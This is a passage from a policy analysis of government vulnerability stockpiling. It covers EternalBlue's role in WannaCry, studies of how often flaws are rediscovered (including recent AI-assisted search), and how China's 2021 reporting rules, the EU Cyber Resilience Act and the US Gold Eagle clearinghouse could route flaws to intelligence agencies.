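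### How much of the damage came from secrecy

The immediate cause of the WannaCry infections was that people had not installed a patch. Every infected health service organisation in England was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows, and any organisation that had installed the March update on all its machines was safe. The update was 59 days old when the attack began on 12 May. In Verizon's 2026 study, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, so a two-month delay is quite ordinary.

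NotPetya is harder to blame on either the flaw or the missing patch. It entered its first victims' networks through the accounting program, without using EternalBlue. Once inside a network, it also collected passwords and used them to spread to patched machines, so one unpatched computer could put the patched ones at risk. Some of the $10 billion would have been lost even if EternalBlue had never existed, though nobody can say how much.

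But the patch was only two months old because the NSA had kept the flaw secret for five years. If the agency had reported it in 2012, most of the computers that WannaCry infected would have had the fix long before 2017. Microsoft issued free patches for Windows XP until April 2014, but by 2017 XP users needed a special contract to get them, until Microsoft made an exception the day after WannaCry began. Criminals would also have had to write their own exploit from the patch, which took skilled people weeks in those days, though some might have managed it. Early reporting would still probably have prevented most of the damage. The NSA would have lost the "unreal" intelligence it got from the flaw, and outsiders cannot weigh that loss because they do not know what the intelligence was.

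Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had called for a treaty against stockpiling three months earlier, compared the loss to thieves taking Tomahawk missiles from the US military, as Fortune (2017) reported. The military cannot disarm a stolen missile from a distance, but an agency that loses an exploit can make every copy much less useful by telling the software's maker about the flaw. The NSA eventually did this. It is not publicly known when the agency realised that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools, but the first leak came seven months before the patch. If the agency had reported every flaw the thieves might plausibly have had in August 2016, users would have had months longer to prepare. A commitment between states could at least require an agency to report a flaw as soon as it has good reason to think it has lost control of it. Agencies would find that far easier to accept than a duty to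 report every flaw.

### Theft and rediscovery

An agency can lose a secret flaw through theft or through rediscovery, when someone else reads the same code and finds the same mistake. A thief may take a whole stockpile at once, along with working exploits that even an unskilled buyer can use. Better security inside the agency makes theft less likely but does not prevent rediscovery.

A target can also capture an exploit when it is used against them, as the former NSA employee feared. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had been using its own versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. One of these tools exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in March 2017, in the same update that fixed the flaw EternalBlue used. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt the tools after observing an NSA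 attack.

Nobody is known to have found EternalBlue's flaw independently during the years when the NSA was using it, but a single case is poor evidence of how often others find the same flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris report in *Taking Stock* (2017) that the leaked NSA tools exploited five serious flaws, one of which someone else had already found and patched. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from that 20%, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock the thieves took.

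### Two measurements from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the think tank RAND, used the records of a private group that had collected more than 200 zero-day exploits between 2002 and 2016. It checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock. Over 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years, treated as a single period, it was 40%.

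Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. They found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last, which makes it hard for a review board to identify flaws that are safe to keep secret.

RAND's two main figures do not fit together very well. If an exploit has the same chance of dying every year and lasts 6.9 years on average, that chance is about 13.5%, more than twice RAND's 5.76%. Part of the gap is probably because exploits also die when their owners publish them or when a software maker happens to rewrite the code. The two calculations also used different subsets of the data, and the yearly rate varied widely. Even so, 5.76% looks more like a low estimate than a middle one.

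Herr and his co-authors instead used the records of software makers. They took serious flaws that people had reported in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how many a second, independent party had also reported before the patch became public. The first version of their paper, in July 2017, covered over 4,300 flaws and put rediscovery at 15 to 20% a year, as Naked Security reported. They then realised that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. After checking the duplicates by hand, they published lower figures in October:

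| Software | Flaws | Reported again | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues also dropped the July abstract's suggestion that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. By October they had concluded that nobody outside the government knew enough about its flaws to make such an estimate.

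The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The method also misses rediscoveries made after a patch comes out, because nobody has a reason to report a flaw the maker has already fixed. The rates therefore cover only weeks or months of exposure, and over 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Flaws that stayed secret for a full year might well have a higher rate.

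### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the difference comes from the kinds of flaw they studied. RAND studied flaws found by people who wanted exploits that would keep working, and who had techniques for finding what others missed. Herr used flaws reported to browser and phone makers by anyone, including many amateurs who use the same tools on the same programs in the hope of the same rewards. Such reports are mostly of easy flaws, which more than one person is likely to find. An agency's holdings probably resemble RAND's sample more closely. But RAND's data are secret, so nobody can check them, and reliable dates existed for only about 127 of the exploits.

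Neither RAND's study nor Herr's measures how often rivals find a flaw and keep it secret, which is what a government most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that RAND measured how often flaws become public, whereas critics of secrecy worry about these rivals. There might be fewer of them than honest researchers, but they are looking for the same kind of flaw that the agency wants.

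People who sell exploits have given much shorter lifetimes. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that exploits last about one year on average and three at most (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). Ablon and Bogart found that exploits the group they studied had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. If the risk of losing an exploit is constant over time, about half of them would be lost each year. A government that buys many of its flaws should probably not rely on the 6.9-year figure.

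### How many flaws stay secret

If others find a fraction r of the flaws each year, the share that only the agency still has after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. For an agency that starts with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Yearly rate | Source of the rate | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 94 | 84 | 75 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, corrected | 87 | 67 | 51 |
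| 15% | Herr and colleagues, low end of the first version | 85 | 61 | 44 |
| 50% | Assumed | 50 | 12 or 13 | 3 |

Even at the lowest rate, others will have found 16 of the 100 flaws after three years. The agency can see which flaws researchers have reported, but if a rival secretly knows about any of the rest, the NOBUS judgement about those flaws is wrong.

At a rediscovery rate of 50% a year, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw in a single month is 5.6%, about what RAND found for a whole year. The yearly review in the US equities process would then come far too late, because others would have found half the flaws by the time the board looked at them again.

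The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, people find the easy ones first, and the rest last longer than the formula predicts, which fits the wide spread of lifetimes that RAND found. The formula also leaves out theft. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals the whole stock. At RAND's rate, the average number of exclusive flaws left after three years then falls from 84 to 72. That average combines an 86% chance that the agency still has about 84 exclusive flaws with a 14% chance that it has none.

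### Whether AI systems find the same flaws

All these rates come from a time when people did most of the searching. In 2026 some maintainers began to see duplicates far more often. Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba reached its developers more than once. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, had seen independent groups using language models report the same flaw while it was still secret. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. They also cite a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks and that attackers tried to exploit before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

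Bagnall's estimate of one third is the closest thing to an update of Herr's 12.7%, because both describe the share of valid flaws that more than one person reports. But it is one developer's impression of one project. A participant in the same discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project without being told that any were duplicates, and saw little evidence for the complaints.

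*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models, given the faulty source code, could find 95 flaws in real programs that AISLE, the researchers' company, had already found with its AI system. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts, and the ten together found 85. Some flaws were much harder to find than others. The median model found 81% of those in JavaScript web applications, but 31% of those in programs written in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software. These results overstate how easily an outsider would find the flaws, because the researchers told each model which files to examine, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of the flaws. AISLE also sells this kind of system. Still, if cheap models can find most of what a specialised system found, an agency with a better model should not assume that others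 cannot find the same flaws.

Whether a model finds a particular flaw also depends partly on chance. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security firm Snyk, models scanned the same small programs five times. When a model found a flaw that Snyk's own tool had also found, it usually found it in all five scans (134 of 158 cases). Of the models' other reports, only 14% appeared in all five scans and about half appeared in just one. Many of these other reports may have been false alarms, but models probably also find some real flaws in one scan and miss them in the next.

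The most informative experiment is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to search 15 open-source projects in two ways. Separate copies of the model, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws. A team of 45 copies that could talk to each other and choose where to search found 266, using about four times as much computing. Only 12 flaws were in both sets.

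The size of that overlap depends on which set of flaws an agency holds. If it held the 21, a rival with the team of 45 would have found 12 of them, or 57%. If it held the 266, a rival running the smaller search would have found the same 12, or less than 5%. So there may be no single rediscovery rate for AI. A government can expect others to miss most of the flaws it finds if it searches much harder than they do, and to find most of them if it searches less. About half of the 266 flaws were in code that the smaller search had not been told to examine, which reduced the overlap.

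### How far this moves the yearly rate

None of these tests measures a yearly rate, and none uses flaws that a government has kept. Public records allow a rough guess at that rate. Lbath and colleagues found that between July and October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025. These flaws are a reasonable proxy for an agency's best ones because they are serious and went unnoticed for years. If RAND's yearly rate of 5.7% still held in 2025 and the risk then grew in the same proportion, the rate would now be between 30% (1 − 0.943⁶) and 48% (1 − 0.943¹¹).

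There are good reasons to think this is too high. Outside the Linux kernel, the age of a flaw is known for only 2 to 3% of records. The increase may fade after AI systems have searched the old code for the first time, although Lbath and colleagues see no sign of this yet. The flaws an agency values most are also probably harder to find than the average old bug.

Attackers also show little sign so far of finding more flaws before the software's makers do. Every year since 2022, between 24 and 30% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws under attack were listed on or before the day their public record appeared, with no trend. That share should eventually rise if criminals secretly rediscover more flaws, but it might not if careful spies do, because victims may never notice their attacks.

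A yearly rate of 15 to 30% therefore seems a reasonable guess for widely used software that many people now scan with AI. At 30%, 34 out of 100 flaws known only to the agency would still be secret after three years, compared with 84 at RAND's rate. A rate of 50% is quite believable for a flaw as simple as the missing length check in Gatehouse, but it is still only an assumption for everything an agency holds.

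Better evidence exists, but its owners have not published it. Anthropic marks findings that duplicate a known issue but has given no figure for the rediscovery it sees. Governments have the best data, because an agency knows when it found each flaw and can see when someone else reported it. The agency could quickly calculate its own yearly rediscovery rate and publish it without revealing any flaws. The rate would leave out flaws that rivals found and kept secret, but other governments and the agency's own review board could use it to check whether the figures from 2017 still hold.

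## Reports that go to governments: China's 2021 rules, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and Gold Eagle

An intelligence agency can also learn of flaws from other people's reports. Since 2021 China has required software makers to tell a ministry about every flaw they learn of in their products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a narrower duty since September 2026, and in July 2026 the United States opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that takes reports from anyone. Officials who hear about a flaw early can help get it fixed and warn the people at risk, but they or colleagues they tell can also exploit it until the patch arrives.

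| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Gold Eagle (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers must, other finders may | Makers must, and so must some open-source organisations | Anyone may |
| Which flaws | All | Those already under attack | Any, but mainly those AI finds |
| First official recipient | The industry ministry | A national emergency team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A federally funded coordination centre |
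| Deadline | 2 days | 24 hours for a first warning | None |
| Bar on the state's own use | None aimed at state agencies | No express ban | A partial one, in a law of 2015 |

### China's two-day rule

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the rules in July 2021 with the internet regulator and the police ministry, and they took effect on 1 September. A maker that learns of a flaw in its product must check it and start fixing it. Within two days, the maker must also send the industry ministry the product's name and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do. The industry ministry passes the report to the police ministry and to CNCERT, the national computer emergency team.

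If the maker of Gatehouse came under these rules, officials would know about the missing length check by day 2. The patch comes out on day 47, so for about 45 days several government offices would have most of what they needed to write an exploit, while the hospitals had no defence. It is less clear how far the rules apply to foreign companies that sell in China.

The rules encourage researchers who find flaws in other people's products to tell the government, but do not require it. They name four official databases that accept reports, one of which belongs to a testing centre run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is released without consulting the maker and the authorities, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. A researcher in Shanghai could therefore tell an American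 company about Gatehouse, but could not warn a hospital in Manila or demonstrate the flaw at a contest in Vancouver.

Much of this is ordinary coordinated disclosure, and China could fairly cite the rules as evidence that it follows norm 13(j). Unusually, though, the state gets the details of every flaw at about the same time as the people who have to fix it.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to keep logs, and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. That was the right thing to do by the usual standards of the field, but the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The two-day duty falls on makers, and Alibaba Cloud had not made Log4j, although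 it used it in its own services. Other Chinese companies will have concluded that it is safer to tell the ministry about every flaw they find.

### Who can read the Chinese reports

A 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, based on Chinese regulations and official websites, found that CNCERT shares vulnerability reports with a group of technical partners. These include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, as well as a university and a security company with past links to military hacking. A report that a maker must send to the industry ministry can therefore legally reach a spy agency.

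The study shows who has access but does not trace any single flaw from a maker's report to its use in an attack. Outsiders could hardly do so, because the victim of an intrusion cannot tell whether the intruder found the flaw independently or read about it in the report.

Older evidence suggests that the Ministry of State Security looks through reports for flaws it can use. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found that the ministry's public vulnerability database was slower to publish serious flaws than minor ones, and that Chinese hackers had been exploiting some of the flaws it published late. The database's operators then changed the recorded publication dates of at least 267 flaws, which hid the delays, probably on purpose.

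Microsoft was the first large company to connect the 2021 rules with attacks. Its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* said that hacking groups based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year, and that this probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rules. It gave five examples, in products from Microsoft, SolarWinds, Atlassian and Zoho.

Those five cases support the conclusion only weakly. At least two of the attacks, on SolarWinds and Zoho products, began before the rules took effect. In most of the five, the maker apparently did not know of the flaw when the attacks started, so it could not have reported it. The hackers may have learned of the flaws from researchers who told the government but not the maker, or they may have found the flaws themselves. Groups that were simply getting better at finding flaws would have produced the same increase.

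The strongest of the five is a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. A team demonstrated it in October 2021 at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest in Chengdu, and Microsoft saw attackers using it within days, weeks before the patch came out. Messages leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government clients, suggest that the police ministry received exploits from the contest. This is better evidence that Chinese agencies collect researchers' work than that they mine the two-day reports, although an agency that does the first would have little reason not to do the second.

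Companies abroad have begun to act on the suspicion. In July 2025 Chinese groups attacked servers running Microsoft's SharePoint a day before the first patches came out, and Microsoft investigated whether someone had leaked the details it gives security firms in advance. It then stopped sending early exploit code to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Chinese security firms now have less time to protect their customers, many of them Chinese companies that had no part in the attacks.

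### China's answer, and the months since Mythos

The Chinese government presents the rules as a way to get flaws repaired faster and to stop people from publishing them recklessly. When Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for the SharePoint attacks, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that China opposes both hacking and smears against China in the name of cybersecurity. Chinese officials often point out that the United States hacks too. In 2022 China's virus emergency centre accused the NSA of breaking into a university in Xi'an that does military research, partly by using unreported flaws.

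The countercharge is partly reasonable because the American government openly keeps some flaws secret. But no American law makes Microsoft hand over the details of each unpatched Windows flaw within two days. China could answer its critics much more convincingly by publishing a rule that bars the state security ministry from using makers' reports.

Mosk searched public records for signs that China tightened its rules after April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos to American firms and barred Chinese ones, and found none. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws than before. If the authorities had told them to publish less, a larger share of the known flaws in Chinese products would have come from independent bodies abroad, which can publish without the maker's cooperation, but that share did not change. Outside researchers, whose rewards depend on publication, would also have lost interest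 in Chinese products, but the number of researchers credited on Chinese flaws rose.

That is good evidence that China did not restrict publication. It cannot show what the ministry does with a report before the maker publishes the flaw, because the public record would look the same whether an agency had used the flaw for 45 days or nobody had used it.

### The EU's duty to report attacks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which governs the security of almost all products containing software sold in the EU, covers far fewer flaws. A maker must report a vulnerability once it learns that someone is "actively" exploiting it. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) explains that this means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. The maker must also report severe security incidents that affect its products. Most of the Act applies only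 from December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026) and covers products that were already on sale.

Reports go through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Brombach noted on 3 September that the site was not yet available, but it was running by the 14th (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A maker must file an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification with a first assessment within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Companies that ignore the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

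Suppose the maker of Gatehouse learns on day 20 that intruders have used the flaw to get into a hospital in Lyon. The maker must send the early warning by day 21 and the notification by day 23. The patch comes out on day 47, so the final report is due by day 61. If a researcher or an AI model finds a flaw, the maker does not have to report it until an attacker uses it.

Each report goes at once to ENISA and to the computer emergency team of one member state, usually where the maker has its main office. That team then forwards the report to its counterparts in every other member state where the product is on sale. For a widely sold product, teams in all 27 countries could learn of an unpatched flaw within a few days.

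### Whether the EU has built a store worth stealing

In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, more than 50 security specialists, including a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote to EU lawmakers objecting to how widely the reports would be shared. They warned that dozens of agencies would have a live list of unpatched flaws, that hackers would try to steal it, and that governments might use it for spying. They also feared that makers would be less willing to work with researchers if each conversation could trigger a report to the state. The letter asked lawmakers to expressly ban using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and to start the reporting deadline only after a fix was available.

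Lawmakers addressed some of these concerns. Flaws found in good-faith research do not count as exploited. Early notifications need to describe only the general nature of the flaw and the attack, so the maker of Gatehouse could mention a memory error in the log-in program without saying that the length of the user name caused it. In exceptional circumstances, the first emergency team may delay passing a report on, for example because wider circulation would create a high risk. ENISA points to a separate 2026 regulation that sets out the conditions. But lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, and the Act does not expressly ban intelligence use.

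But the list is probably short. Google counted an average of 11 zero-days a month under attack in 2026, and Mosk cites research which found that such flaws stay unpatched for an average of 34 days after someone detects the attack. That implies about 12 unpatched flaws on the list at any one time, or about 25 at the August rate of 22 a month. The real number may be higher, because the Act covers baby monitors and other household devices that Google's analysts may not watch. By comparison, 10,740 flaws of all kinds became public in August. If one office received flaws at that rate, two days after their discovery, and held each for 45 days, as in the Gatehouse example, it would have about 16,000 at any one time.

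Flaws already under attack are also a poor addition to a stockpile, because at least one other party is using them, the maker knows about them, and a patch is on its way. A spy agency that received the Gatehouse report on day 23 would have 24 days to use the flaw before the patch came out, and longer against customers who were slow to install it. That might still be worthwhile for an urgent target. But a thief would gain much more from stealing Anthropic's list of more than 4,000 reported and unpatched flaws, or an agency's own collection.

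The Act may make it harder for intelligence agencies to keep flaws secret. If the maker of Gatehouse discovers a break-in at a European ministry's network, it generally cannot tell whether the intruder is a criminal or an intelligence service, and it has to report the attack either way. If the NSA had secretly used a flaw for years, emergency teams across Europe could learn of it within days of a victim first noticing it. The same would happen to a flaw used by a French or German agency, although a team may delay sharing a report if doing so would harm its own country's essential interests. An agency could abuse that exception to protect an operation, but only until the maker had written a patch.

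### The American clearinghouse

The United States has chosen a voluntary scheme. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse should keep participants from all searching the same software, find and confirm vulnerabilities, and help get patches written and distributed in a sensible order. The order directed the Treasury to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

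The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it was already receiving reports. The Treasury leads it, with help from CISA and the Defense Department. The launch statement does not mention the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, the government did not specify at the launch who would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

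Reports enter through VINCE, a web platform run by the CERT Coordination Center, which is part of a Defense Department-sponsored research institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre was passing reports between researchers and makers long before Gold Eagle. Anyone can file a report, anonymously if they wish, according to the law firm Steptoe. Software then discards duplicates and tries to confirm that the flaw is real. According to CISA, as reported in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), reports that meet its requirements for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE. Analysts at the centre can then contact the maker.

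A researcher who found Gatehouse with an AI model could still report it directly to the maker, and most people will. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that nobody would see Gold Eagle as the first place to report a flaw, but that people would use it when a flaw needed national coordination. Gatehouse might need that coordination, because the maker may not know which hospitals run its product, and the government can reach them through channels the maker lacks.

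### What critics say about Gold Eagle

Specialists mostly doubt that the government can do much about the number of flaws. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. She thinks a clearinghouse could save volunteers a lot of work by confirming reports and removing duplicates first, but they would still have to write the patches. Gold Eagle also cannot stop researchers outside the scheme from searching the same programs and reporting the same flaws. Lorenc thinks even the checking is less useful than it was, because people who use the best models have become much better at separating real flaws from false alarms.

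Using it to spread patches and warnings has more support. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are interested in, and could tell a water company which of 50 updates to install first. Moussouris is sceptical of that too, because the right order depends on how each organisation uses the software, so a hospital's order will differ from a bank's. Both points seem right. A central office can identify the few flaws everyone should fix this week, as CISA already does with its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting, but it cannot rank the rest for everybody.

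Money and trust are more immediate problems. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Treasury also lacks the long relationships that CISA and the centre have with researchers and vendors. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software firm Corridor, would rather the government restore CISA's lost staff. He sees no need for a new body when companies have begun to coordinate reports among themselves.

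Companies also worry about the consequences of reporting. A lawyer quoted by American Banker warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share certain information with the government. An official told reporters at the launch that Gold Eagle depended on this law (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). Few company lawyers will be happy to rely on it if Congress renews it for only weeks at a time. It was due to expire on 30 September, and in early September the House of Representatives approved an extension only to 11 December (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*).

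The objection that the Europeans raised in 2023 applies more strongly to Gold Eagle, because its store is not limited to flaws under attack and could hold thousands that no attacker has yet found. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could "hit one bug jackpot". FDD, a Washington institute that broadly supports the scheme, also expects it to become a high-value target. Its brief, *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), recommends strict limits on who can see what. In July, officials were still designing a way to send details of the flaws to those who need them without leaks.

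### Whether the NSA could use what comes in

Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to disclose a flaw to the software's maker or the public. It also does not mention the VEP or ban using the clearinghouse's findings for spying or attack. The stated purpose is to get flaws patched, and the order gives the NSA only a consulting role in forming the clearinghouse. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* therefore goes further than the text supports when it concludes that the NSA and other agencies will decide whether and when flaws get fixed. But nothing in the order would prevent this, so whether it could happen depends on other rules and on where a flaw comes from.

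If a researcher reports Gatehouse through VINCE, the flaw would be hard to keep secret. CISA has confirmed that its established disclosure standards still apply, and the CERT Coordination Center's long-standing policy is to publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not there is a patch, with some exceptions. For Gatehouse, that would be two days before the patch. The researcher can also tell the maker or the press if nothing happens. An agency that wanted to use such a report would have to act quickly, much as a Chinese agency would with a two-day report.

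The 2015 law gives some further protection. Federal agencies may use information that companies share under it only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes. The list rules out most ordinary espionage, such as reading a foreign ministry's mail, though an agency's lawyers might argue that breaking into a suspected attacker's network helps to identify a threat. But the law also lets agencies share the information widely within the government, including with the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence. An analyst who has read about Gatehouse cannot forget it, and if the NSA later appears to find the same flaw on its own, outsiders could not tell whether the report had helped.

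The law may also not cover everything companies will send. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a September 2026 client note from the law firm Wiley, advises companies that are unsure about this to look for protection in the contracts that govern participation. The government has not published any contract that forbids offensive use.

The clearinghouse's own discoveries have the weakest protection. Under the order, it must find vulnerabilities as well as receive them, but the 2015 law's limits apply only to those that others share. Suppose a government engineer working for Gold Eagle runs a model over Gatehouse and finds the missing length check. No outside researcher is waiting for a patch. The flaw would qualify for the VEP, and an agency that wanted to keep it could ask the equities board to decide. The government has not made public its policy on whether Gold Eagle's staff would send the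 flaw there or simply tell the maker.

The US government could settle the question with one sentence, as it did in 2020. That year CISA ordered civilian agencies to open programmes through which outsiders could report flaws in the agencies' own systems, and it forbade the agencies to submit those reports to the VEP or any similar process. The officials who wrote the order evidently understood that researchers would not help a government that might turn their reports into weapons. A similar rule for Gold Eagle would barely limit the NSA, which could still search for flaws with its own staff and models.

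The scheme's effort to prevent duplicate searches could also affect which flaws the NSA keeps. If the NSA held Gatehouse and told the clearinghouse that it had already searched the program containing it, the other participants might search elsewhere and miss the flaw. There is no evidence that this has happened, but participants would have no way to notice. Gold Eagle could prevent it by having a second team search every important program, though this would waste some computing.

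The other is early access to AI models. The order sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, and developers can attach conditions on use. Without them, the NSA could search widely used software for up to a month before the software's makers had the same tool. Anything it found would be its own discovery and would go to the equities board, if anywhere, rather than to Gold Eagle.

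The NSA's access could also benefit the public. The government could require the agency to compare each incoming report with the vulnerabilities it already holds and to tell the equities board about every match. The board would then have direct evidence that someone else had found the same vulnerability.

### To whom a state promises to report

The effect of reporting a vulnerability under these schemes depends on who receives the report. Only the maker of Gatehouse can write the patch, so a report to a government office doesn't fix anything by itself. If the maker already knows, as it does under the Chinese two-day rule and the Cyber Resilience Act, the state gets a flaw that will last a few weeks. If a researcher tells only the government, the flaw can last for years, and the state has gained it for its stockpile without having to find or buy it.

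A promise between states to "report vulnerabilities" would therefore be easy to keep and achieve almost nothing unless it named the recipient. China could cite the number of reports its industry ministry receives, and the United States the number Gold Eagle receives. Both numbers could be very large even if the Ministry of State Security and the NSA disclosed none of the flaws they found themselves. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require each government to tell the software's maker about the flaws it knows of, including those reported to it by others. It would also have to bar every official who learned the details from exploiting a flaw before it was patched.

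## Proposals of 2026 for a commitment covering AI-found flaws

No state or group of states appears to have formally proposed a commitment to report flaws its AI systems find. In 2026, several people and companies asked governments to change how they handle vulnerabilities, but most addressed only the United States. The closest thing to an official discussion took place at the UN.

### What states said at the UN in July

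The Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum, held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. France, Japan and Brazil were among the delegations that described AI as automating the discovery of vulnerabilities, according to UNIDIR's summary of the week, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

The United Nations transcript *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records the debate on norms. Costa Rica wanted governments to turn the norms into practical measures, including responsible vulnerability disclosure. Italy asked for coordinated disclosure procedures and legal safeguards for researchers who act in good faith. Norm 13(j) and its guidance already cover both requests, and neither delegation mentioned flaws that a government itself finds.

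Delegations disagreed about whether to add norms. The EU and the Pacific Islands Forum gave priority to carrying out the existing eleven. Armenia thought states could add voluntary norms over time, and Brazil saw room for both old and new norms as long as everyone agreed. Morocco did not want the list to be fixed, and gave AI as one of its reasons. Some delegations would have been sympathetic to a proposal on AI-found flaws, but adopting it would have required the consent of every participating state.

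States last tried to do more with norm 13(j) in July 2025, when they considered including it among their confidence-building measures as the working group finished. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that the idea lacked broad support and that states dropped or deferred it. If governments would not do that with a norm under which they need only "encourage" reporting, a duty on their own agencies will be much harder to agree on.

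Colombia suggested that states publish how they interpret particular norms, which each can do without anyone else's consent. A government could announce that it reads norm 13(j) as covering its own intelligence agencies and describe what those agencies will do. The EU has published an overview of how it carries out the norms, so a format already exists.

Two thematic groups of the Global Mechanism are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, with critical infrastructure as their main theme, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism*. A proposal about flaws in hospital or power-station software would fit that agenda, but one covering every flaw an agency finds probably would not.

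### Proposals from outside governments

Healey and Daniel argue in their September essay that the expected surge in AI-found vulnerabilities requires changes to the US process for keeping flaws for offensive use. They take it as given that most governments conduct offensive cyber operations, and they describe the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific to do so. Because they do not oppose government hacking, their call for change is harder for agencies to dismiss than Microsoft's was in 2017. Their proposal would bind only the United States, but it could have some influence abroad, as the existing US process may have had.

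Melissa Hathaway's article, "Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI", has a wider scope. In the abstract that Schneier reprinted, Hathaway argues that disclosure must become "a coordinated national and international resilience effort" of governments, software vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency teams. Hathaway reasons that the industry spent decades releasing software quickly and leaving faults to be fixed later, and that AI models in the United States and China can now find those faults. Hathaway wants faster repair, large-scale coordination of patching and sustained investment in automated repair before adversaries use the flaws.

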